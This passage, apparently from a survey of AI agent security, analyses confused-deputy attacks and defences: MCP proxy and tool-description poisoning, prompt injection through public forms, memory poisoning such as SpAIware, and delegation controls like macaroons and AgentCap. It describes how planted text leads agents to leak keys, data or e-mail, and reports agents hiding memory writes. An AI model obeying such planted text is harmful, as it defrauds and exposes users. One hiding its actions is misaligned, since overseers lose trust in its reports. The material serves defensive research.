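ScopeGate can also allow harmful calls. It checks each argument against a separate list, so it would accept a call that pairs a permitted account with a permitted amount from a different purchase. Its ceiling applies to one call at a time, so many small refunds could add up to a large loss unless the operator limits the total elsewhere. The money check would let through a price of zero, because it guards only against paying out too much. An attacker limited to permitted values can do much less damage, but may still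 influence which of those values the agent uses. This is much like the implicit designation that Rajani and colleagues found capabilities could not prevent.

The protection also depends on complete mediation, meaning that no call with side effects can bypass the check. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate only inside the agent's own application, though the design also allows it to run as a separate program or at a central gateway.

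### The proxy server in the Model Context Protocol

Some confused deputies in agent systems would remain even if nobody could mislead a model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP *server* offers tools, and an MCP *client* in the agent's software calls them. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), has a paragraph headed "Confused Deputy Problem" about a server that acts as a *proxy*, or go-between, for another company's service.

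Suppose a proxy gives agents access to an online calendar. Users approve or refuse each application on the calendar service's own web page. If a user approves, the application eventually receives an *access token*, a string of characters that lets it use the account. The calendar service treats the proxy as a single application with one fixed identifier, whichever client is using it. After a user first approves the proxy, the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser so that the user doesn't have to approve it again.

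The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this arrangement if the proxy lets new clients register themselves. The attacker registers a client and gets the user to open a link that starts a new authorization. The calendar service receives the familiar identifier and the cookie, so it skips the approval page. The proxy then completes the authorization for the attacker's client, which can then access the user's calendar through the proxy.

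The proxy fully meets the definition of a confused deputy. The attacker decides which client gets access and could not have obtained that access alone. The attack relies on an approval the user gave for a different client. The cookie plays the same role as in cross-site request forgery. No language model is involved, so neither better training nor a check on a model's tool calls would help.

To prevent this attack, the specification requires a proxy with a fixed identifier to get the user's consent separately for each client that registers itself, before the proxy contacts the other service. The consent page must name the client, list the access it wants and show where the tokens will go. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) keeps this rule. The July 2026 version of the protocol discourages the kind of self-registration that the attack needs, but proxies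 that still support it remain exposed.

MCP servers must also reject tokens issued for other services. These requirements don't provide authorization for each call. A valid token shows that a client may contact the server on a user's behalf, but not that the user wants a particular refund sent to a particular account. The protocol also makes authorization optional.

An MCP server can give a client a *state handle* for something like a shopping cart, and the client returns it as an argument in later calls. Under the MCP guidance, servers must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should tie each handle to the logged-in user. This is sensible because handles are ordinary text, which an attacker may be able to guess or obtain. State handles therefore also differ from references in a capability system, where holding a reference to the cart would be sufficient permission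 to use it.

### Misleading tool descriptions

Attackers can also exploit a weakness in MCP by misleading the model. A server's developer writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated that a hostile server can put instructions for the model in these descriptions. Users may never see these instructions because many applications display only a short summary.

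Invariant Labs, a security company, tested this in the code editor Cursor with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description led the agent to read private files, including a key for logging in to other computers, and to send their contents to the server as an extra argument.

In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to the hostile server and to a trustworthy one that sent e-mail. The hostile server's description of its adding tool contained a false rule about the e-mail tool. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the hostile server's tool for the attack to work, so a log of calls would show only calls to the e-mail tool.

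These attacks fall outside the threat model of Costa and colleagues, who assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. They also resemble Hardy's Trojan horse, since the user has installed something made by the attacker. The resemblance is close when the server runs on the user's own computer, where it may be able to read the private files without the agent's help. A remote server lacks that access and has to get the agent to use the user's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy. Willison also discussed these attacks as a confused deputy problem.

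A user who inspects a description before approving a server is still at risk, because the server can change the description later. Invariant Labs recommends that applications show users the full descriptions and *pin* them, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved text and checking it for changes. Pinning detects later changes, but a description that was misleading from the start would stay approved. The company also recommends stricter boundaries between servers. Per-call authorization would have stopped the redirected e-mails if the software had compared each recipient with the one the user named.

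### Public forms

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets people build agents without programming. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text entered in a SharePoint form could make one of these agents e-mail customer data to an attacker, using actions already connected to the agent. Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar flaw involving a public form for sales enquiries. According to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), the security company Capsule Security discovered both flaws, and both vendors have issued fixes.

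The CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the Microsoft flaw (CVE-2026-21520), rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its assessment two days after the record's publication in January.

The record classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes how the attacker got in. The outcome also fits the definition of a confused deputy. A stranger who could only fill in a form chose where the data went, and the agent used its own permissions to read the data and send the e-mail.

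Restricting such an agent to addresses inside the company would have blocked the leak, whatever the form contained. But companies often put up forms so that they can reply to strangers. The recipient's address would then be legitimate, and the check would have to cover the data in the message.

### User approval

The simplest form of per-call authorization is to ask the user. Users know things that no list includes, such as whether they meant to pay a new supplier. In the example by Siu and colleagues, a recipe website specifies which of the user's payment methods to use. A clear question about the payment method would return that choice to the user, who is entitled to make it.

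A confirmation prompt has to show what the agent is about to do. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, Cursor asked for confirmation before running the adding tool, but even the expanded view hid part of the input, including the stolen key, so a careful user would have seen nothing wrong. The MCP guidance requires applications that offer one-click installation of a server on the user's own computer to show the exact command that will run, without shortening it. Applications should show tool calls in full too. The software should then run the call with exactly the values the user saw, because those are the only ones the user approved.

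Users may not think carefully about a permission request, even when it is complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists people among the weak points that a secure design must allow for, since a user may not understand a request and may allow a harmful action. Frequent requests make this worse through *approval fatigue*, in which people get used to clicking "yes". If a coding agent makes 300 tool calls for one task and asks about one in ten, the user has to answer 30 requests, nearly all of them about harmless steps.

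Developers therefore exempt actions that seem safe, and attackers look for mistakes in the exemptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not before running a common one for testing network connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in an address passed to this command. Looking up the address delivered the keys to the attacker. Anthropic had in effect exposed the tool without per-call authorization, treating the command as safe whatever its arguments.

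The Copilot Cowork leak relied on a similar exemption, which covered messages to the user's own inbox. Checking the recipient would not have helped, because the recipient was the user. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, adds that the leaked data could include download links that work without a login, which would give the attacker whole files.

Approval works better alongside fixed rules than in place of them. Software could refuse calls that no user should be able to approve, run those that clearly match the policy, and request approval for the few that remain. ScopeGate can only allow or deny calls. If it could also request approval, a payment to a new supplier could wait for a person's decision instead of failing. The decision would have to come directly from that person, not through the model.

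The software also has to get approval from the right person. When the user is the attacker, such as an employee requesting everyone's salaries or a stranger trying to reset someone else's password, the user would approve the call. Approval has to come instead from someone responsible for the data or the account. When an agent processes public forms overnight, there may be nobody to ask, so it needs either a rule strict enough to work unattended or a queue that holds doubtful calls until morning.

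## Memory that lasts between sessions

An instruction planted in a web page normally has no effect after the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts without it. But many agents now have a *long-term memory*, a store of text kept between sessions. If planted text gets into that store, it can influence conversations weeks later.

### What agents save and when they read it

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory holds preferences, policies and other information, such as the user's usual airline. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds instructions that the agent follows when a similar task comes up. Some agents keep their memory in a database, while others, such as the personal agent OpenClaw, use text files that include a profile of the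 user and dated notes.

Four events can cause an agent to write to its memory:

- *An explicit instruction:* some text tells the agent to remember something.
- *A standing policy:* the developer's system message tells the model to save whatever seems important, and the model applies this to everything it reads.
- *Compaction:* the conversation ends or grows too long, and the agent saves a summary of it.
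- *A completed task:* the agent writes up the steps it took so that it can repeat them.

All of these can happen without a request from the user. The explicit instruction may come from a web page, and a summary may cover strangers' e-mails as well as the user's messages.

Stored text returns to the model's input in several ways. As Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hidden in Memory*, ChatGPT adds all its memories to each conversation, while the memory package Mem0 searches for entries similar in meaning to the user's request. Hermes, another personal agent, copies its memory into the system message at the start of each session. A sentence from a stranger's e-mail can therefore end up in the system message, which developers rank above the user's messages.

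### From an outsider's text to the user's wish

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) give the example of an e-mail that falsely claims a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address. When the user asks it in a later session to e-mail that colleague, it sends the message to the saved address, which belongs to the attacker. A log of the later session would look normal, because the user made the request and the agent read nothing from outside.

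The attack works because the agent saved the claim without recording who made it, and then treats it as fact. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where entries came from. Summarizing makes this worse, since "a message from an unknown sender says the address has changed" can easily become "the address has changed".

The agent is a confused deputy twice here. It first writes a stranger's text to the user's memory, using a permission the stranger lacks, and later sends the stranger a message from the user's e-mail account. In the small language that Rajani and colleagues studied, the memory would be a cell belonging to the user, and provenance tracking would block the first step because the value came from a less trusted source. Most agents allow the write and then trust the text as they trust the rest of their memory.

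Memory also weakens rules that apply to one session at a time, such as Meta's Rule of Two. An agent could read strangers' web pages on Monday without access to private data, then handle private mail on Tuesday without reading anything from strangers. Each session seems to follow the rule, but a memory saved on Monday brings the untrusted text into Tuesday's session. A developer has to count memory as an untrusted input unless something controls what goes into it.

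### SpAIware

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to free users and several paid plans in September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The same month, Rehberger published the SpAIware attack, which exploited both this feature and the Mac app's failure to block images from unsafe addresses.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that began when a user asked ChatGPT to analyse an untrusted document or used it to open an untrusted website. Text planted in the document or website led ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory. ChatGPT added that memory to every new conversation, so its answers from then on included an invisible image that leaked the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server. An ordinary leak through images would have ended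 with the first conversation.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported that websites could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Rehberger demonstrated the full attack in June, and OpenAI released a fixed version of the app in September. The fix stopped the leak through images, but websites and documents could still make ChatGPT save memories.

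*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the attack to three broken principles:

- *Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base:* the memory presumably served as a trusted record of the user's preferences, so text from third parties should not have changed it.
- *Least privilege:* the app could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request called for it.
- *Secure information flow:* information from a trusted store reached an untrusted server.

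The paper's summary table marks only tamper resistance and information flow for this attack, but the text also names least privilege twice, so the table probably omits it by mistake. Under least privilege, the app could have contacted only the servers it needed, which would have prevented the leak. OpenAI's fix limited where the app could send data but left the memory as easy to tamper with as before.

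Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack that used this remaining weakness. ChatGPT saved instructions from a shared file to memory, then carried out the attacker's task before it answered any of the user's questions. In the demonstration, the task was leaking sensitive data.

These were research demonstrations, but companies have started to use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported a growing trend in which a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page may secretly influence what the user's assistant recommends later.

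### What controlled studies found

Success rates for memory poisoning depend on how much access researchers give the attacker. In a 2025 study of an attack called MINJA, the attacker could query the agent directly. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites MINJA's success rates as more than 95% for planting memories and more than 70% for the later attack on most datasets, but notes that the tests mainly used idealised settings. Direct access is realistic if many people share one agent and its memory. Torres and colleagues point out that with a personal agent, the attacker would need the user's login.

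Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document that the user shares with an assistant. They tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using one reusable attack pattern. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. For memories meant to change how an agent uses its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%.

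They tested the later stages separately by adding false memories to a store of harmless ones and starting new conversations. When the new request was on a related topic, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time. In agent tasks on related topics, the agents acted on a retrieved memory in 60% to 89% of cases. With all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

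The team also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of several assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the results show that real products were vulnerable but not how often an arbitrary attack would succeed.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limited the attacker to a single e-mail, with no access to the agent and no feedback. They trained a model to write these e-mails by testing drafts on a simplified agent of their own. An attack counted as a complete success only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory.

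In background runs, where the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, the attack succeeded completely in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded on either model.

The choice of test cases raises these rates. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when inserted directly. If the other 92 had also been tested and all had failed, OpenClaw's rate would have been about 47% instead of 87.5%.

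The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), a round-up of disclosures from July, describes what appears to be the same research. In a test with an inbox connected through Google sign-in, the e-mails passed normal spam filters, and the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning in more than half of cases.

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes on 3,240 test cases, using the same model for both. Hermes saves more freely, and its compaction threshold is easier to reach. Hermes stored the planted instruction in 67% of cases on average, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. A stored instruction later affected Hermes in 65% of cases and OpenClaw in 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

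The low figure for OpenClaw is compatible with the 87.5% in the e-mail study. Dash and colleagues used a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and did not train a system to write the planted text. Zhang and colleagues did train one, and they trained it to favour the files that OpenClaw loads in every session, so the agent did not have to search for the false memory.

*MemPoison* (2026) found corrupted behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases across ten undefended agents. It was more common when the false memory came from a tool result or another agent than when it came from user input.

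### Recording origin and restricting writes

The most direct fix for memory entries that lose their origin is to store the origin with each entry. The surrounding software should add this label, because it can identify which tool fetched the text. Summaries complicate this, because a single summary may combine the user's instructions with a stranger's e-mail. The software then has to either give the whole summary the stranger's low level of trust or make the agent summarise each source separately.

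A label also needs a sensible rule for using it. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a second model scores each candidate memory before the agent saves it. Its middle setting computes

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

and saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted e-mail has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, so an instruction in such an e-mail gets a vulnerability of 0.8 and AM-Sentry rejects it. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so the false address in their own example gets 0.08. If the scoring model considers the address essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust at all, and AM-Sentry saves it.

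The strictest setting checks whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, and an optional screen checks memories again when the agent retrieves them. Either might catch the false address. In Torres and colleagues' tests without AM-Sentry, attacks planted about 98% of false memories and activated about 60%. They report that adding AM-Sentry greatly reduced successful attacks while preserving the agents' usefulness.

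Screening text for injected instructions works less well against false memories, because a false memory need not contain an instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience.

Another approach is to limit whose text can make an agent save a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues added instructions to the system message not to form memories from outside content. Their best wording cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false preferences from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. Direct requests from users to save something still worked, so the defence interferes little with normal use, even though it is unreliable.

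Software could enforce the limit by disabling memory writes once a session contains outside text. That would stop the false address, but the agent would also fail to record a real change of address or a deadline extension that arrived by e-mail. People use an assistant with memory partly to keep track of such changes. Software that accepts any write following a user's message would be more convenient but easier to fool. Dash and colleagues tested planted text that triggers the write only after the user gives an ordinary "yes", and it succeeded in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes.

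### Asking, separating and forgetting

Asking before each save gives the user a chance to reject a false entry. Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which the user's request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done:

| Agent and model | False memory saved, ordinary request | False memory saved, report requested | Complete success, ordinary request | Complete success, report requested |
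|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

Complete success fell mainly because the agents reported the memory writes, not because they stopped making them. A user would still have to notice the report and delete the memory. The Sonnet models concealed many of the writes despite being asked to report them, so the surrounding software should notify the user and show the exact text and its source.

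Asking the user to confirm a memory before saving it would be safer than telling them afterwards, but it can lead to approval fatigue, and an agent running in the background would have to hold new memories until the user returned. The user might also approve a false address that looks plausible.

If each task has its own memory store, text saved while planning a holiday cannot affect the user's accounts. But the user then has to repeat general preferences or maintain a shared store, which also needs protection. The benefit may also be small, because most of the danger is within the task where the false memory seems relevant, and separate stores do not remove that danger. Pulipaka and colleagues found that requests on related topics retrieved false memories at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 18% for requests on unrelated topics.

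Automatic expiry limits how long a false memory can do harm, but an attacker may need only a few days, or may send the e-mail again. Expiry also deletes useful entries, and the preferences that users most want an agent to keep are often the oldest. Deleting the original entry is not enough if the agent has copied its content into newer ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, therefore distinguishes false memories that persist from those that spread. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that refines its procedural memory may build later versions of a procedure around a planted step.

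### When the user asks the agent to remember

Suppose a user asks an agent to remember a supplier's ordering guide. The user has authorised the write, so neither restricting who can write to memory nor asking for confirmation would stop it. A short expiry would delete the guide while the user still needs it. The guide also belongs in the purchasing store, where a false payment instruction in it would do the most harm.

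A record of the guide's origin still helps. The agent can save the guide as the supplier's document rather than as the user's preferences, and the software can then let the agent use it to answer questions about delivery times but not to decide where to send money. But if the user wanted the agent to follow the guide, including the payment instructions, then the user has endorsed the text in Rajani and colleagues' sense, and origin tracking no longer protects the actions the endorsement covers.

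The software can limit the endorsement by storing the version the user saw and asking the user what the agent may use it for. It can also check the receiving account against a verified list whenever the agent makes a payment, since that check does not depend on the agent's memory.

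## Authority passed from one agent to another

Developers often split a task among several agents. One agent, the *orchestrator*, plans the work and gives parts of it to *sub-agents*, which may have their own tools and logins. Surapani and colleagues show how a harmless request can turn into a payment along the way:

1. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message in which an outsider has planted text.
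3. The text asks for an action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator gives this job to a finance sub-agent but does not pass on the read-only limit.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service confirms the caller's identity, but it cannot tell that a stranger's message prompted the request or that the user had only allowed reading.

The planted text may never reach the finance sub-agent. It receives an ordinary instruction from the agent that normally directs it, so training the sub-agent to resist hostile documents would not help much.

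### What the payment service can know

The payment service has access to the credential, the amount and the recipient, but not the user's task. It can therefore enforce a spending limit or a list of approved accounts. If the request carries no record of who delegated what, the service must either refuse every payment of this kind or allow this one.

The software around the orchestrator, by contrast, can record the user's request and the source of each piece of text, but it cannot stop a sub-agent that reaches the payment service by another route. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places.

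They trace a similar case in which the agent does receive the user's limit along with the task. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and planted text in an invitation leads the agent to request the user's salary data and e-mail it to an outsider. The agent's grant covers only reading that week's calendar, so both requests fail whether or not anything recognises the invitation as hostile.

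### Conditions that can only restrict

Under attenuation, authority can shrink but never grow as it is passed on. An orchestrator that may only read invoices could not give the finance sub-agent the right to pay them. Capsicum enforces attenuation within one operating system, but agents on different computers need a form of authority that they can send to each other.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed for passing authority from one party to another. A macaroon carries a list of *caveats*, which are conditions that every request made with it must meet. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat and pass the macaroon on without contacting the service that issued it, but nobody can remove a caveat.

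Their example is a service that stores numbered chunks of data. The service has a secret key K, and each step produces a new signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, random identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk between 100 and 500")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation is read")

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code. The macaroon contains the identifier and the caveats as plain text, but only the last signature. Someone who holds s₁ can add a read-only caveat by computing s₂, then pass on the restricted macaroon. The recipient can see the caveat but cannot remove it, because that would require s₁. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the final signature with the one in the macaroon, and checks the request against every caveat.

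Only a party with K can verify a macaroon, so the agents that pass it along cannot check it. A basic macaroon is also a *bearer* token, which means anyone who copies it can use it within its caveats.

The original macaroon design includes caveats on time and on arguments. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for identifying agents, is unfair to that design when it argues that caveats are too simple to express time limits, budgets or constraints on a tool's arguments. Budgets are harder to express, because the service has to count earlier requests as well as check the current one.

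### Why some designs take an intersection

Suppose an orchestrator has a finance sub-agent pay some bills. The sub-agent also has permissions of its own, because it works for other departments:

| Source of authority | Largest payment | Suppliers | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's grant to the orchestrator | €2,000 | A, B, C | 18:00 |
| Orchestrator's grant to the sub-agent | €500 | A, B | 17:00 |
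| Sub-agent's own permissions | €5,000 | B, C, D | No limit |
| All three together | €500 | B | 17:00 |

Each grant is narrower than the one before it. But if the payment service also accepts the sub-agent's own login, the sub-agent could pay €5,000 to supplier D, which the user never allowed. Taking the intersection prevents this, because an action then needs permission from every source. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines the effective authority of a chain as

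K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

where each K is the set of unexpired permissions at one step. In Tallam's model each set must already be a subset of the previous one, so the intersection is simply the last set. The intersection does more work in *CAPMAS*, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), where every user and agent has a fixed set of permissions. A central identity service allows an action only if the user, every agent in the chain and every caveat permit it.

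Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy problem because the deputy can never do more than its caller. The argument holds when a user asks for too much, but not when an attacker plants text, because the attacker is not in the chain. In the example above, an outsider could still cause the sub-agent to pay supplier B €500 that nobody owes. The intersection, like Gallo's rule, also needs exceptions for legitimate deputies such as Hardy's compiler.

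Limiting each sub-agent's authority does not limit their combined authority. An orchestrator could give the same €500 limit to two sub-agents, which could then spend €1,000 between them. Preventing this requires a shared count of what all the sub-agents have spent.

CAPMAS uses macaroons to pass authority between agents. For a question about the salary of a project's leader, the orchestrator keeps its own broader token and gives one sub-agent a copy restricted to project records and another a copy restricted to personnel records. Adding a restriction to a macaroon took about a thirtieth of the time needed to get a narrower token from a central server. However, the language model took about 10 seconds of an average 10.8-second request, so users would hardly notice the difference today.

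### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a reference monitor for delegated tasks. In their main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator has another agent format the summary. Their grants could look like this:

| Part of the grant | Orchestrator | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
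| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal systems | Reply to the user |

Each grant also names its holder, limits further delegation, and records whether it has been revoked. A trusted program called an *adapter* creates the first grant from the user's task. The prototype uses templates for this, while a real deployment would combine company policy with confirmation from the user.

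The monitor then checks every proposed action, and it does so outside the model. The holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination must fit the grant, and every grant above it in the chain must still be active, so a sub-agent that starts work after the user cancels the task can do nothing.

The first test had 45 attacks in which an agent tried to send data to a forbidden destination, widen a grant or act after revocation. The monitor blocked all 45 and allowed 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that any correct implementation would pass, because each attack required something outside an active grant. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, so they would have provided little protection without the monitor.

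A more informative test compared five treatments on complete workflows, using scripted agents:

| Treatment | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Data labels without delegation records | 20% | 100% |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard leaked as often as a simple list of permitted destinations. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten of these actions, which the list allowed.

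The design needs accurate labels to determine which data to block. The software that fetches data is supposed to attach these labels, but in a test with adaptive attacks, the prototype relied on labels declared by the untrusted agent, so an agent could send secret data without declaring a label.

All of DelegateGuard's leaks in the workflow test came from code review, one of the five workflows, in which the agent was supposed to post a public comment. The 20% figure therefore depends on which workflows the researchers chose. When they treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks disappeared.

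### A permitted destination that outsiders can see

Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1 explains the code review leaks. It applies to any monitor that checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not the content or amount of the data. If such a monitor permits a destination that outsiders can observe, an agent can send secret content there and the monitor will allow it.

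The proof compares two messages. Suppose the monitor allows an agent to post a harmless review comment. The agent then submits a second comment that reveals an unpublished vulnerability but has the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination. Everything the monitor checks is the same for both comments, so it must allow the second one too, and anyone who can read that comment learns about the vulnerability.

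The proposition covers "arbitrary secret content", which is too broad if the labels are reliable, because a secret with a different label would change what the monitor sees. An agent could then leak only the kinds of data that its grant allows at that destination. That is still a serious problem in code review, where the agent needs information about the vulnerability to do its job. The result is close to Rajani and colleagues' finding that capabilities cannot stop a deputy from copying an attacker's data into a protected cell. In both cases, the deputy uses the right permission and the harm comes from the data.

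A scan or a person therefore has to examine the content. The scan in the test caught every leak, but it looked for a marker the researchers had put in the secret. Real secrets have no such marker, and an agent can reword or encode them. The scan also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending confidential data to people entitled to it. For public comments, a person could approve the exact text before the agent posts it.

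### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new capability for each tool call, in the form of a signed token that specifies the agent, action, resource, session, stated purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. In its sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

The developer writes the policy, and a separate program issues the tokens. The program issues a token only if the agent has a high enough trust score and is not in isolation. The policy must also list the tool and the stated purpose, and protected arguments must come from an acceptable source. The agent must hold tokens for any required earlier steps, and the new token must not create a forbidden combination. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

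The model generates the stated purpose, so checking it provides little protection on its own. The check on arguments protects more. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document that the agent retrieved, but the payment can go ahead if the recipient also appears in the user's request.

An agent can delegate a token that expires sooner or allows fewer calls than its own, but the action and resource must stay the same. It therefore cannot narrow permission to pay three suppliers to just one of them, which it could do with a macaroon by adding a caveat.

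Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
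| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that it had not labelled. Both models ran under the same policies, so GPT-5.4 presumably had the same gaps but resisted the attacks that used them. An attacker who studied the policy might succeed more often than these fixed attacks did.

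The trust score could also let an attacker stop the agent from paying anyone, even when the planted text fails to steal money. By default, an agent starts with a score of 0.8, each refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refused request would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make payments again.

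### What existing systems lack

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, asked whether existing systems would contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They list eight requirements:

- Every action traces back to a person's grant.
- Delegation can only narrow authority.
- A stolen credential does not work for anyone else.
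- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revocation takes effect promptly.
- A log that resists tampering records every privileged action.
- Software outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

Dantuluri and Sundi found that three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of these requirements by default. They ran an attack scenario on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules meet the requirement for short-lived tokens and partly meet several others, but they do not make each agent's authority narrower than that of the agent before it. Surapani and colleagues found the same gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where an agent that receives a subtask works under a role's permissions rather than a narrowed share of the user's authority.

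Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine existing standards and mechanisms, and none met all eight requirements. OAuth, the usual standard for giving an application access to an account, has an extension for exchanging one token for another. *AIP* objects that only the central server can narrow a token's permissions and that the new token has no record of the earlier chain. Dantuluri and Sundi say the extension does record the chain. Both can be right, because the field for earlier parties is optional.

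Most of the necessary parts exist separately. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, no standard combines them so that each handover produces a token that is narrower, short-lived, tied to the receiving agent and checked outside the model.

Researchers built a small broker that uses signed tokens to limit what each sub-agent can do. In a test, it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any sound signature scheme should. In simulated tasks, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. The size of that reduction depends on the simulated environment, but the limit on each sub-agent would stay the same in a larger one. The broker has not yet run with a live model, and a compromised agent could still misuse the one or two actions it needs.

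Deployed systems may be less secure than the standards allow. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without authentication.

### Who writes the grant

All these designs need a precise grant of authority, but users make vague requests. "Deal with this week's invoices" could mean summarising them, checking them or paying them. Surapani and colleagues call the missing record an *authorization envelope*. It specifies the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time and depth of delegation.

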